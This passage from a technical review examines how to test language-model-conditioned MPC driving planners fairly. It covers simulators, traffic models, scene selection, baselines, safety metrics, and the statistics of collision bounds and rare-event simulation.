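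If the car stays safe with every answer the interface allows, that result does not depend on which language model is connected. Engineers can then replace the model and retest mainly for comfort, speed and how well the car follows the passenger's instructions. If safety depends on good answers, they have to repeat the safety tests after every change of model, prompt or language.

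## Choosing the simulator, the traffic and the rival planners

A simulated test can reveal only the faults that the simulator can produce. A car that brakes too hard on snow won't skid in a simulator that doesn't model tyre grip, and a reckless lane change looks safe if the simulated driver behind always makes room.

### What each simulator leaves out

| Simulator | Motion of the ego vehicle | What the planner receives | Other traffic | Roads |
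|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighwayEnv | Simple geometry, no tyre slip | Exact positions and speeds | Rule-based | Mostly motorways |
| SUMO with IDSim | Steerable car that IDSim adds to SUMO | Exact positions and speeds | Rule-based | Street networks with junctions and signals |
| CARLA | Physics engine with tyres and suspension | Camera and lidar data, or exact positions | Rule-based, with scripted hazards | Artificial towns and motorways |
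| nuPlan | Simple geometry, no tyre slip | Positions of recorded road users, and a map | Replayed or rule-based | Real streets in four cities |
| CommonRoad | Several models, from simple to detailed | Exact positions and a map | Recorded or scripted | Hand-made and imported scenes |

The largest collection of real scenes is nuPlan, which Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, built from 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. They left out heavy rain and night driving because these conditions would have made their automatic labels less reliable. nuPlan also doesn't model tyre slip. VLM-CASE helped mainly on snow, so a test on nuPlan would show almost no benefit, and CARLA was the right choice for it.

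A planner in nuPlan outputs a series of future positions, and a standard tracking controller turns them into steering and acceleration. An MPC can easily supply these positions, but the test then mainly measures the MPC's planning rather than its control of the car.

CARLA renders camera images that a VLM can take as input, but Karnchanachari and colleagues object that it lacks realistic maps and traffic. They also note that CommonRoad offers only a few hand-made scenes, along with tools for importing others. CommonRoad's analysis software is more useful than its scenes. Lin and colleagues used that software to calculate reachable states and times to collision for SanDRA, but ran their closed-loop tests in HighwayEnv.

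Scores from HighwayEnv, including reports of no collisions, are hard to compare across papers because there is no standard test setup. Wang and colleagues used three lanes, Lin and colleagues used four or five lanes for six seconds at a time, and Atsuta and colleagues used 50-second runs.

Papers that name the same simulator or dataset may also have run different tests. Hartmann and Naghizadeh used scenes from CARLA, nuPlan and Waymo but ran them in a separate simulator, PufferDrive, so their results are not scores on the CARLA or nuPlan benchmarks. Software compatibility can also limit comparisons. *CaRL* (2025), a planner trained by reinforcement learning, was compared with different rivals in CARLA and nuPlan because each rival's code worked with only one of the two.

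### Recorded traffic and the intelligent driver model

The simplest way to add traffic is to replay a recording. Every other car moves as it did in the recording, whatever the ego vehicle does. If the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the car behind may drive straight into it. The nuPlan score counts only collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault, which removes many of these false crashes. But replayed drivers cannot negotiate, so the test is a poor measure of how well a planner merges into a gap that another driver has to open.

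Reactive traffic responds to the ego vehicle. In most simulators it follows the intelligent driver model (IDM), a formula from 2000 that sets a car's acceleration from its speed v and the gap s to the vehicle ahead:

dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + v·Δv / (2√(ab))

Here v₀ is the driver's desired speed, a the maximum acceleration, b a comfortable braking rate and δ an exponent, usually 4. The desired gap s* consists of a standstill gap s₀, a time gap T and a term that grows with the closing speed Δv.

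Suppose the ego vehicle pulls in at 15 m/s, 20 m ahead of a car that is travelling at its desired speed of 20 m/s. With a and b both at 2 m/s², T at 1.5 seconds and s₀ at 2 m, the desired gap is 2 + 30 + 25 = 57 m. The acceleration is then −2 · (57/20)², or about −16 m/s². That is twice what tyres on a dry road allow, although braking at a little over 0.6 m/s² would have prevented a collision. The simulated driver also reacts instantly. Some simulators cap the braking, but even then a cut-in that would alarm a human driver tends to end without a collision.

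Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Planners Meet Reality* that IDM cars cannot react to vehicles in neighbouring lanes, so they ignore the ego vehicle until it enters their lane. Such passive traffic, they note, can hide a planner's faults and bias rankings. A human driver who wants to change lanes may edge towards the marking and wait for someone to make room. IDM cars do not respond to this, but they always give way once the ego vehicle cuts in.

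In nuPlan, only the vehicles follow the IDM. Pedestrians and cyclists always replay their recorded paths, because Karnchanachari and colleagues considered their behaviour too hard to model. A pedestrian therefore doesn't respond when the car approaches a crossing cautiously.

### How much the traffic changes the ranking

Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, tested two planners on 30 difficult lane changes and found that the traffic model determined which one scored higher. SPDM is a rule-based planner that assumes other cars keep their present speed. Their own planner, BIBeR, works out how the ego vehicle and the surrounding drivers would respond to each other. In IDM traffic, SPDM scored 84.07 out of 100 and BIBeR 81.17. When they replaced the IDM with SMART, a model that has learned to imitate recorded traffic, SPDM fell to 63.40 and BIBeR to 70.03.

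This is partly because IDM cars are easy to predict. Distelzweig and colleagues found that the constant-speed assumption fits IDM cars much better than it fits more human-like traffic. They added a constant-speed filter to BIBeR for the IDM tests, which raised its lane-change score to 84.53. The filter is a sensible way to score well on the benchmark, but it adapts the planner to the simulator.

Learned traffic may not simply expose the weaknesses of rule-based planners, although *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) concluded that it does, using another traffic model. That model is based on diffusion, a technique that generates motion by gradually removing noise. The table combines the paper's results with those of Distelzweig and colleagues on the same set of hard scenes. The first two planners are rule-based or mostly so, and the other two learned from recorded driving. Where the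 papers' IDM scores differ slightly, the table shows both.

| Planner | IDM traffic | SMART traffic | Diffusion traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 75.2 | 74.0 | 67.3 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 76.1 | 72.2 | 67.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68.8 / 69.2 | 63.1 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF | 60.3 / 61.6 | 57.5 | 73.4 |

More realistic traffic favours the learned planners with only one of the two traffic models. They gain 7 to 13 points and overtake the rule-based planners with the diffusion model, but lose points and stay behind with SMART.

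One possible reason is that the traffic in nuPlan-R stays close to the recording. Only the cars that interact most with the ego vehicle respond to it, and the rest replay their recorded paths. A planner that imitates recorded drivers should do well there. The recorded human driver's score fits this explanation, rising from 68.8 in IDM traffic to 85.9 in the diffusion traffic. Peng and colleagues have evidence that their traffic is realistic. For example, its times to collision match the recordings much better than those of IDM traffic. But Diffusion Planner drove the ego vehicle in those tests, so the evidence is weaker for encounters with a planner that drives differently.

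Lane-choosing language models are especially exposed to this problem, because the HighwayEnv tests used IDM traffic or something close to it. The TU Delft design's ramp collision with an uncooperative driver suggests what such tests can miss.

A tester should therefore run the same scenes with at least two traffic models and include some simulated drivers that do not make room. If the planners' ranking changes with the traffic model, it reflects the traffic as much as the planners.

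### Choosing the scenes

Hand-picked scenes are useful for testing a specific mechanism. Yang and colleagues built snowy scenes in which the car ahead brakes to test whether a friction label prevents skidding. Such a test can show that the design works in those conditions and why, but it cannot give a crash rate for ordinary driving because nobody knows how often the chosen scenes occur.

The designer may also unintentionally pick scenes that suit the design. Using scenes assembled by others reduces this risk. One such set is interPlan, which has 80 scenes altered by hand to include parked vehicles in the way, jaywalkers and lane changes in dense traffic. The 30 lane changes in the SMART experiment come from this set.

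Selecting scenes by how badly an existing planner handled them is riskier. Test14-hard, the set behind the table above, contains the 20 scenes of each of 14 types that the rule-based planner PDM-Closed handled worst, out of 100 scenes per type. If two equally good planners each fail independently in 10 of 100 scenes, the 20 worst scenes for planner A include all 10 of its failures but only about two of planner B's. Planner A then fails in half of the "hard" scenes and planner B in about a tenth. Scores on Test14-hard are therefore biased against PDM-Closed and its close relatives. It is fairer to select the scenes with a planner outside the comparison, or to pool the worst scenes of every planner in it.

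Random draws avoid this problem and allow an estimate of average performance, but only for the population they sample. Val14, the usual nuPlan test set, has 1,118 scenes, with up to 100 for each of 14 types. A rare type can therefore count as much as a common one, so the average does not describe a typical hour on the road. In HighwayEnv, a random seed sets the starting positions. For each motorway in the SanDRA test, Lin and colleagues ran 10 seeds three times each, so the 30 runs contain only 10 different starting arrangements.

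In an adversarial search, software looks for scenarios that make the planner fail. It might vary when the car ahead brakes, how hard it brakes and how close another car cuts in, using the result of each run to choose a more dangerous one. A single avoidable crash proves that the design has a fault, but the search doesn't measure how often that fault would matter. Finding no crash proves little unless the search covered every case. The search also needs limits on how the other cars behave, since no planner can avoid a vehicle that swerves into it from one metre away. Each rival planner should get its own search with the same number of attempts, because replaying the crashes found for one planner against another would bias the comparison against the first, as in Test14-hard.

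None of the LLM-conditioned MPC tests described so far includes an adversarial search. Such a search would suit these designs well because it could vary the language model's answer along with the traffic.

Test scenes should differ from those used for training, whichever method supplies them. Li, Gong and colleagues trained the fast network of their driving agent in one CARLA town, where the agent reached a driving score of 32.9. In two towns that were new to the network, the agent scored 23.2 and 28.3. It still completed 84% and 94% of the route on average, so it had not merely memorised the streets. However, the training data for the large model behind the agent included every town.

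### The rivals a fair test needs

If an LLM-conditioned MPC drives well, the cause could be the language model, the controller, the fallback or easy traffic. Comparing it with six rival planners helps to separate these explanations.

| Rival | What the comparison measures | Designs tested against it |
|---|---|---|
| Same MPC with fixed settings | The benefit of changing the settings at all | LanguageMPC, VLM-CASE, VLM-MPC, MPCxLLM, the delivery robot |
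| Same MPC with a simple rule making the choice | The benefit of a language model over a few lines of code | VLM-MPC, in part |
| Same MPC with the true labels | The harm from the model's mistakes | None |
| Learned planner | Whether training could replace the whole design | LanguageMPC |
| Language model without an MPC | The contribution of the controller | The 2023 motorway design, the design of Atsuta and colleagues, VLM-MPC |
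| End-to-end driving model | How the design compares with a single network that drives from camera images | None |

The most serious omission is a comparison with a simple rule. For lane choice, the rule could be "take the lane with the longest clear stretch ahead, if the car behind there is far enough away". For LanguageMPC, it could be a higher safety weight at every junction. Without this comparison, we don't know how much the language model itself contributes. VLM-MPC comes closest to including one, with its lookup table of stored settings.

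The rival with the true labels would be easy to add. CARLA already holds the road surface and the weather, so a program can pass them to the controller in place of the VLM's answer. If this version does no better than the one with the VLM, a more accurate VLM would not help, and the remaining failures come from the controller or the limits. If it does much better, the VLM's mistakes are the problem. A request such as "I am feeling dizzy" has no true label, but settings that a person has tuned for that request can be used instead.

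Comparing the design with learned planners and end-to-end models addresses the broader question of whether it is worth building at all. The reinforcement-learning planners that Sha and colleagues chose in 2023 crashed far more often than the MPC with fixed weights, so beating them was little evidence for the design, and stronger planners now exist for comparison.

Hartmann and Naghizadeh chose rival planners that isolate the effect of each part of the design. Besides the original network and the version with a constrained MPC, they built a version whose MPC has no limits for road edges or other vehicles. Comparing this version with the original network shows what the optimiser changes, and comparing it with the constrained version shows what the constraints add. A study of an LLM-conditioned MPC could also add its components one at a time, with the language model last.

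For a fair comparison, every rival planner also needs the same fallback, the same information and a similar amount of tuning. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combined two existing planners and put a shared safety check behind them. At-fault collisions fell to 16, from 25 for each planner alone. However, the shared check could brake at 8 m/s² in an emergency and worked at any speed, while the planners' own checks braked at 4.05 m/s² and worked only below 5 m/s. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the stronger safety check, which either planner could have used on its own.

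### The nuPlan score and the planner that beat the learned ones

For each scene, nuPlan calculates

score = (product of four pass marks) × (5·TTC + 5·progress + 4·speed limit + 2·comfort) / 16

and multiplies the average over all scenes by 100. The pass marks cover at-fault collisions, staying on the road, driving in the right direction and making some progress. A serious failure in any of them reduces the score for the whole scene to zero. A faultless drive that comes too close to another car loses the TTC term and scores 69.

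In 2023, PDM-Closed, a planner with no neural network, won both closed-loop parts of the nuPlan competition at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference. Every tenth of a second, it makes 15 candidate plans by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane, using the IDM to control the speed in each. It then simulates the plans, assuming other vehicles keep their speed, scores them with measures like nuPlan's own, and follows the best. If even the best plan leads to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes.

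On Val14 it scores 92.84 with replayed traffic and 92.12 with IDM traffic. The learned planners of the time score far lower, with 73 and 72 for PlanCNN and 69 and 64 for Urban Driver. Even the plain IDM planner, which only follows the lane and the car in front, beats both with 76 and 77.

This result weakened the usual argument for learned planners, which was that rule-based ones perform poorly. It can also be explained by how closely PDM-Closed matches the benchmark. The planner picks its plans using nearly the same measures that determine its score, and it drives by the same formula as the reactive traffic. It also cannot change lanes, which lowers its score only a little on Val14 but a great deal on interPlan, where it scores about 41.

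Any nuPlan test of an LLM-conditioned MPC should include PDM-Closed, which takes little compute and works much like a sampling MPC with 15 samples. But an MPC whose cost function rewards something other than the nuPlan score, such as a wider gap in fog, will score lower than PDM-Closed for reasons unrelated to safety. The tester should either match the cost function to the score or report collisions separately.

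### A language model that adjusts PDM-Closed

*LLM-Assist* (Sharan, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2024) adds a language model to PDM-Closed. PDM-Closed drives alone until the predicted score of its best plan falls below a threshold. GPT-3 then receives a description of the scene and the scores of the rejected plans. It can change seven settings, including the position in the lane, the target speed, the gap to the car ahead and the limits on acceleration and braking. PDM-Closed makes new plans with these settings and scores them. This repeats until a plan is good enough or the call limit is reached. If the limit is reached first, the car follows the plan with the best predicted score.

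Among the designs with a published score on a shared benchmark, the one by Sharan and colleagues is the most similar to an LLM-conditioned MPC. They also tested a version in which GPT-3 wrote the path directly.

| Version | Replayed traffic | IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed alone | 92.51 | 91.79 |
| GPT-3 writes the path | 90.11 | 90.32 |
| GPT-3 changes the settings | 93.05 | 92.20 |

In this comparison, the same language model made the planner worse when it wrote paths but slightly better when it changed settings, which supports leaving path planning to the controller, as LLM-conditioned MPC does.

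The improvement is small, though. With replayed traffic, the collision measure rose from 98.05% to 98.31%, equivalent to about three of the 1,114 scenes. Differences in set-up affect the score almost as much. GPT-3 added 0.54 points, while the score of 92.84 that other researchers report for PDM-Closed is 0.33 points above the one in this table.

Sharan and colleagues also tested whether a wider search could replace the language model. When PDM-Closed tried 8,505 combinations of settings at every step, its score fell to 77.78, and the share of scenes with an adequate time to collision dropped from 93% to 63%. They attribute the drops to the assumption that other cars keep their speed. Scoring more plans in an imperfect simulation makes it more likely that the winning plan's safety has been overestimated.

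This does not settle whether GPT-3 was necessary. The wide search ran constantly, while GPT-3 acted only when PDM-Closed predicted trouble, and it suggested only a few settings. A fairer rival would use the same trigger and then try a short fixed list of settings, such as a slower speed, a larger gap and a shift to either side. If that also gained half a point, the gain would be due to the second attempt rather than the language model.

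### Where the benchmarks stood in 2026

Scores on nuPlan have risen since then. The table gives results from papers published between January 2024 and April 2026.

| Planner | Type | Val14, replayed | Val14, IDM | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Rule-based and learned | 95.56 | 94.18 | 54.10 |
| FlowDrive* | Learned, with rules added | 94.81 | 92.96 | 44.05 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned | not given | 93.8 | not given |
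| LLM-Assist | Rule-based, with GPT-3 | 93.05 | 92.20 | not given |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 92.84 | 92.12 | 41.23 |
| BIBeR with filter | Rule-based plans, learned predictions | 91.92 | 92.75 | 60.05 |
| CaRL | Learned | 91.3 | 90.6 | not given |
| Recorded human driver | Replay | 93.53 | 80.32 | 14.76 |

Mosaic had the best Val14 scores in April 2026. At every step it takes one plan from PDM-Closed and one from FlowDrive*, rejects any that would cause a collision within two seconds, and follows the better remaining plan. GIGAFLOW, which learned by driving among copies of itself, beats PDM-Closed in IDM traffic, so the 2023 result no longer holds for every learned planner.

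Planners have little room left to improve on Val14. Two score higher than the recorded human driver even with replayed traffic, where the human's path fits the other cars exactly. The human scores low in the other columns because a recording cannot react when IDM cars deviate from the original traffic, or when someone has placed a parked vehicle in its path.

The interPlan column separates the planners better. Le Large and colleagues report a 22.8% gain over the better of their two component planners, but they do not include BIBeR in their comparison, which had scored about six points higher a few months earlier.

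Neither Le Large and colleagues nor Distelzweig and colleagues included an LLM-conditioned MPC in their nuPlan comparisons. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues used nuPlan scenes for the TU Delft design but reported its behaviour in selected merges rather than a benchmark score.

Bench2Drive is a widely used test in CARLA, with 220 scenes in 12 towns, including fog, night driving, roadworks and accidents. *SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, February 2026) reported a driving score of 90.71, against 85.94 for SimLingo, the strongest rival it was compared with. All five systems compared are vision-language-action models, and none is an LLM-conditioned MPC.

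SteerVLA still divides the work in a similar way. One model generates an instruction from the scene, such as "accelerate cautiously with a slight left adjustment", and a second model turns the instruction into a path, which PID controllers follow. The second model takes the place of the MPC, but it has no explicit constraints that an engineer could inspect.

In an ablation, splitting the work between two models raised the score from 85.94 to 88.81 with the same training labels, and more detailed labels with written reasoning added another 1.90 points. The split also added a second model of about a billion parameters, so some of the first gain may come from size. On a set of 11 kinds of unusual scene, the lead over SimLingo grew to 8.04 points, but Gao, Tan and colleagues chose that set themselves.

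SteerVLA takes 2.51 seconds to compute each decision, and the simulator requires 20 decisions per simulated second. One second of driving therefore takes about 50 seconds to compute, and the simulation is paused during that time. An LLM-conditioned MPC could run in CARLA with its real delays, which might narrow or reverse a score gap measured with the simulation paused.

An MPC design would need software that finds other road users in the camera images to compete fairly on Bench2Drive. Most published designs take those positions directly from the simulator, an advantage the vision-language-action models lack. On nuPlan every planner receives the positions, so a design that chooses lanes from a written description could enter with little extra work. The 30 interPlan lane changes would be a good first test, using SPDM as a rival planner and running each scenario with both IDM and SMART traffic.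 A VLM is harder to test on nuPlan because only 128 of the 1,282 hours include camera and lidar data, and the recorded images no longer match the scene once the ego vehicle leaves the recorded path.

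## Measuring safety and deciding how many runs are enough

Even a fair test can produce misleading results. Some metrics give bad driving a good score, and a test with no collisions may have included too few runs to rule out frequent crashes.

### Nine metrics and their weak points

| Metric | Definition | A bad planner can still score well if |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | Runs with a collision, divided by all runs | it hardly moves |
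| Success rate | Runs that meet the study's definition of success, divided by all runs | the definition ignores near misses |
| Failures per kilometre | Failures divided by the total distance driven | the route has long easy stretches |
| Minimum TTC | The lowest time to collision in a run, usually averaged over runs | it follows closely at a matching speed |
| Boundary clearance | The smallest distance between the car's side and the lane edge | it skids at an angle |
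| Mean speed | Distance divided by time | it crashes before the slow parts |
| Comfort | Often root-mean-square acceleration or peak jerk | one violent stop averages out over a long run |
| Steps with no feasible plan | The share of control steps at which the solver finds no plan | its constraints are soft or too loose |
| Time in fallback | The share of driving time under the fallback | it crashes without triggering the fallback |

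A collision rate means little without a measure of progress. In the 17-episode lane-change test by Wang and colleagues, the rival system crashed in eight episodes, changed lane in seven and did neither in two. A planner that never tried to change lane would have had no collisions, but also no successes.

Yang and colleagues define success more strictly than avoiding a crash, but their success rate still doesn't show how close each run came to one. On a dry road, every controller passed all 18 runs with a braking lead vehicle, though the minimum TTC averaged 1.51 seconds for plain MPC and 2.73 seconds for VLM-CASE.

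TTC also misses some dangers. A car 3 m behind another at the same speed has an infinite TTC, although it would crash if the car ahead braked hard. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises a test that the European Commission submitted to a UN working group in October 2026. The test used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large set of recorded drives. It compared how well metrics separate crashes from normal driving, using the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a random crash looks more dangerous on the metric than a random stretch of normal driving, so guessing gives 0.5. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and TTC scored 0.832, which means TTC ranked the pair in the wrong order about one time in six.

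Averaging the minimum TTC over many runs also hides the worst run. In the wet runs with a braking leader, plain MPC's minimum TTC averaged 0.96 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.89, so some runs must have come close to zero. The lowest value and the fifth percentile are more informative than the mean.

The clearance that Yang and colleagues report is

c = (w − w_v) / 2 − |e_y|

where w is the lane width, w_v the car's width and e_y its distance from the lane centre. This formula ignores the car's angle, although their safety constraint includes it. A car 4.5 m long and 1.9 m wide that skids at 5° reaches 0.19 m further out at its corners than one that points straight ahead. VLM-CASE's minimum clearance on snow without traffic averaged 0.18 m, and at that clearance and angle a corner would already be over the line.

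Root-mean-square acceleration can similarly obscure a brief spell of hard braking. A one-minute drive at constant speed except for one second of braking at 8 m/s² scores 1.03 m/s², the same as a minute of gentle acceleration and braking at 1.03 m/s² throughout. Reporting the peak as well distinguishes the two drives.

The share of steps with no feasible plan can be compared only between controllers with the same constraints, because a designer can bring it to zero by softening every limit, and in basic MPPI it is always zero.

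Time in fallback is the hardest of the nine measures to interpret. Two versions of SanDRA drove all 90 runs without a collision, but one used the fail-safe action in 7.4% of steps and the other in 26.9%. A high share can come from poor choices by the language model, strict rules or difficult starting positions, and a low share can mean that the trigger is faulty. A tester can check whether the fallback was necessary by saving the state just before it starts and rerunning the scene without it. If the car drives on safely, the fallback was probably a false alarm. EU approval tests also look for unnecessary braking. Under the regulation (published on EUR-Lex), an automated car must not block traffic with too many emergency stops, or start emergency braking harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid.

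### Runs that end early

On snow with no other traffic, plain MPC and the version with fixed limits left the lane in 12 of 18 runs, while VLM-CASE stayed in the lane in every run. But the two controllers that left the lane had a lower lateral error (the average distance from the lane centre) than VLM-CASE.

| Controller | Runs completed | Mean lateral error (m) | Mean of the minimum clearances (m) |
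|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MPC | 6 of 18 | 0.06 | −0.07 |
| Fixed limits | 6 of 18 | 0.05 | −0.14 |
| VLM-CASE | 18 of 18 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Yang and colleagues explain that a failed run stops when the car leaves the lane, so the failing controllers' averages come mostly from the easy driving before that moment. Suppose a 1 km route starts with 300 m of straight road, where any controller stays within 0.03 m of the centre, and continues with bends, where a good one averages 0.25 m. A car that slides off at the first bend scores 0.03 m, compared with 0.18 m for a car that finishes. Minimum clearance avoids the problem here because it records the departure as a negative number.

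Leaving out failed runs can be just as misleading. The minimum TTC in this study excludes every run in which the car left its lane. VLM-MPC therefore scores 3.42 seconds on snow with a braking leader, better than VLM-CASE on a dry road, although the average omits half of VLM-MPC's snow runs. Mean speed covers only successful runs, so plain MPC's 48.7 km/h on snow comes from the lowest target speed on each map, while VLM-CASE's 44.0 km/h includes target speeds of up to 90 km/h.

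Failures per kilometre can differ between controllers that failed equally often. VLM-MPC and the version with fixed limits each failed nine of 18 snow runs with a braking lead vehicle, but their rates were 2.09 and 1.62 failures per kilometre. These figures imply total distances of about 4.3 and 5.6 km, so the rates differ only because VLM-MPC drove a shorter distance.

The fairest comparison of lateral error, speed or comfort uses only the stretch of road that both controllers completed in the same scene, with the failures reported separately.

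### A composite score without collisions

Sha and colleagues combine four measures into an overall cost, lower being better:

cost = P_eff + 1.5·t + 15·P_acc + 20·P_dist

P_eff measures how far traffic falls below its maximum speed, t is the crossing time in seconds, and P_acc and P_dist are safety penalties. For LanguageMPC at junctions with signals, this gives

13.9 + 1.5 × 25.7 + 15 × 1.31 + 20 × 1.20 = 96.1

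Crossing time accounts for 38.6 of those points. The weights are chosen to make the four terms similar in size, which is convenient but unrelated to how much each term matters for safety.

The printed penalties are

P_acc = Σ max(0, d_i − d₀) and P_dist = Σ d_i · f(a₀ − a_i)

where f switches from 0 to 1 when its argument becomes positive. Elsewhere in the paper d is a distance, and with that meaning P_acc would penalise large gaps. The formulas make sense if d is another vehicle's deceleration and a is its distance from the ego vehicle. Both penalties then measure how hard other traffic has to brake, and hitting a vehicle that never brakes adds nothing to either.

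The cost formula does not include collisions. In emergency obstacle avoidance, ADP, one of the four reinforcement-learning planners, crashed in 11 of 25 scenes and has a cost of 141.7. The fixed-weight MPC crashed in only 8 but has a worse cost, 150.7. A penalty of more than 3 points per collision would reverse their order.

The paper's introduction says LanguageMPC reduces overall cost by 18.1% against learned planners and 16.4% against MPC, but these figures don't match the table either. Summed over the table's five scene types, overall cost is 493.8 for LanguageMPC and 678.1 for the fixed-weight MPC, a reduction of 27%. The reduction is 30% against ADP, the learned planner with the lowest total. The introduction may use figures from an earlier version of the experiment. The reduction against MPC also ranges from 2% at roundabouts to 40% at junctions with signals, which a single percentage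 doesn't show.

### What zero collisions can rule out

If a planner crashes with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 20 runs, 3/n is a good approximation. The table applies the formula to five tests in which a design had no collisions. The last column assumes that repeating the same starting situation adds no information.

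| Test | Runs | Upper bound | Distinct situations | Upper bound if repeats add nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway design by Wang and colleagues | 5 | 45% | 5 | 45% |
| Their staged lane change | 17 | 16% | 17 | 16% |
| GPT-4o with MPC, by Atsuta and colleagues | 30 | 10% | 30 | 10% |
| VLM-CASE with a braking leader | 54 | 5% | 18 | 15% |
| SanDRA with set-based prediction | 90 | 3% | 30 | 10% |

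A bound of 45% means that a design that crashed in 45% of episodes would still have a 5% chance of completing five episodes without a crash. It doesn't mean that the motorway design is likely to crash that often.

Wang and colleagues also mention that their five episodes contain 1,500 control steps. Treating each step as a separate trial gives an upper bound of 0.2% on the risk per step, which amounts to 45% over an episode of 300 steps. Counting steps instead of episodes therefore gives a much lower figure without providing stronger evidence of safety.

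Repeats seem to add little in VLM-CASE's tests. On snow without traffic, the two failing controllers completed every run at the lowest speed on each map and failed every run at the higher speeds, so all three repeats of each scenario ended the same way. Repeats did sometimes differ. Plain MPC failed 17 of the 18 snow runs with a braking leader, so it completed one repeat of a scenario and failed the other two. The right bound for the 54 runs therefore lies between 5% and 15%, probably nearer 15%. A tester with time for 54 runs learns more from running 54 different scenarios once than from running 18 scenarios three times each.

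The bound also applies only to situations like those in the test, not to a winter's driving.

Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs end in a collision takes 299 independent runs without one, and showing fewer than 0.1% takes 2,995. If one collision is allowed, the 1% target takes 473 runs. The tester has to fix the number of runs in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes the upper bound on the collision rate too low.

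### Showing that one planner is better than another

A small test can still show that one planner beats another if the difference is large. In the lane-change test, the staged design had no collisions in 17 episodes and the rival had eight. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance alone would divide eight collisions this unevenly if both systems were equally safe. The probability that all eight fall to the rival is

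C(17,8) / C(34,8) = 24,310 / 18,156,204 ≈ 0.0013

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Counting the opposite result as well gives a p-value of about 0.003. So the test supports "safer than this rival in these scenes", even though the staged design's own collision rate could be as high as 16%.

The evidence for the braking fallback is weaker. The published percentages for the version without the fallback match three collisions in 13 episodes, not in the 17 episodes stated. The version with the fallback had no collisions in 17 episodes, and comparing the two gives a p-value of 0.07.

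Repeats can also exaggerate a difference between planners. On snow without traffic, VLM-CASE failed none of its 18 runs, while the planner it was compared with failed 12 of 18, a difference with a p-value of 0.00003. Counting each scenario only once gives no failures in six against four in six, and the p-value rises to 0.06. There is still a good physical reason to believe the result, because a controller that assumes dry grip will take snowy bends too fast. But repeating the same scenarios adds no evidence that the advantage holds on other roads.

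When both planners drive the same scenes, the tester should compare them scene by scene and count only the scenes where exactly one of them crashed. In 125 scenes, LanguageMPC had 3 collisions and the fixed-weight MPC had 13. Sha and colleagues don't report how many of these happened in the same scenes, but the p-value is between 0.002 and 0.02 whatever the overlap, so the overall reduction is probably real. For the emergency scenes alone, where LanguageMPC had 3 collisions and the fixed-weight MPC had 8, the p-value is at least 0.06.

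Safer planners are harder to tell apart. A tester needs about 2,300 independent runs of each planner to have an 80% chance of detecting that one crashes in 1% of runs and the other in 2%.

### The distance needed to match human drivers

Human drivers rarely crash, so showing that automated cars match them takes far more driving than any of these tests contain. The best-known estimate comes from the research organisation RAND, quoted in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018). It starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Injuries are more common, at about 77 per 100 million miles in the US in 2013, so the same calculation gives about 3.9 million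 miles without an injury.

Showing an improvement over human drivers takes even longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) compares three estimates of the distance needed, all based on death rates: 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement (RAND), 5 billion for 50% (Volvo) and 30 billion for 99.9% (Mobileye). According to the paper, all three are flawed because they rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. For example, if there are no crashes, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of error of zero, which would mean the test had proved the cars perfectly safe.

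VLM-CASE drove at most 134 km in its 198 runs. A simulator could in principle supply the missing distance, but the language model would need a lot of computing time. At 100 km/h, 440 million km takes 4.4 million hours of simulated driving. If the VLM gives a new answer every two seconds and each answer takes 1.18 seconds to compute, the VLM alone would need about 300 years on one graphics processor.

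### Making rare events common

Rare-event simulation shortens the test by making dangerous situations more frequent and then correcting for the change. In importance sampling, the tester raises the probability of an event from its natural value p to a higher value q, and counts each resulting crash as p/q of a crash. Suppose that the car ahead makes an emergency stop in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the simulator raises this to one in two. If 20 of 1,000 runs end in a crash, all of them after such a stop, the estimated natural crash rate is

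20 × (0.0001 / 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.000004

or four crashes per million encounters. Ordinary simulation would need about five million runs to produce the same 20 crashes. Unlike an adversarial search, this method also shows how often the crashes would happen.

Another method, called splitting, divides the path to a crash into stages. The simulator copies the runs that reach each stage and continues them with new random events. If 10% of runs reach a TTC below 3 seconds, 10% of those reach a TTC below 1 second, and 10% of those crash, the crash rate is 0.1%. Splitting only works if something random remains after the copy, because copies of a scene with fixed traffic and a fixed language-model answer would all end the same way.

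Both methods depend on inputs that the simulator can't supply. If emergency stops are ten times more common on real roads than the tester assumed, the crashes that follow them are too. For an LLM-conditioned MPC, the tester also needs to know how often the language model gives a wrong answer on real roads, and in which conditions.

Multiplying an average error rate by an average crash risk can be badly wrong, because the model may make most of its errors where they are most dangerous. Suppose that 90% of driving is by day, where the VLM misreads the road in 0.1% of scenes and 1% of those misreadings cause a crash. At night it misreads 5%, and 20% of those cause a crash. The true crash rate is

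0.9 × 0.001 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 0.1%

The average error rate is 0.59% and the average crash risk per error is 2.9%. Multiplying them gives a crash rate of 0.017%, about a sixth of the true rate. Testers should therefore estimate both numbers separately for each kind of condition.

### When the simulator is wrong

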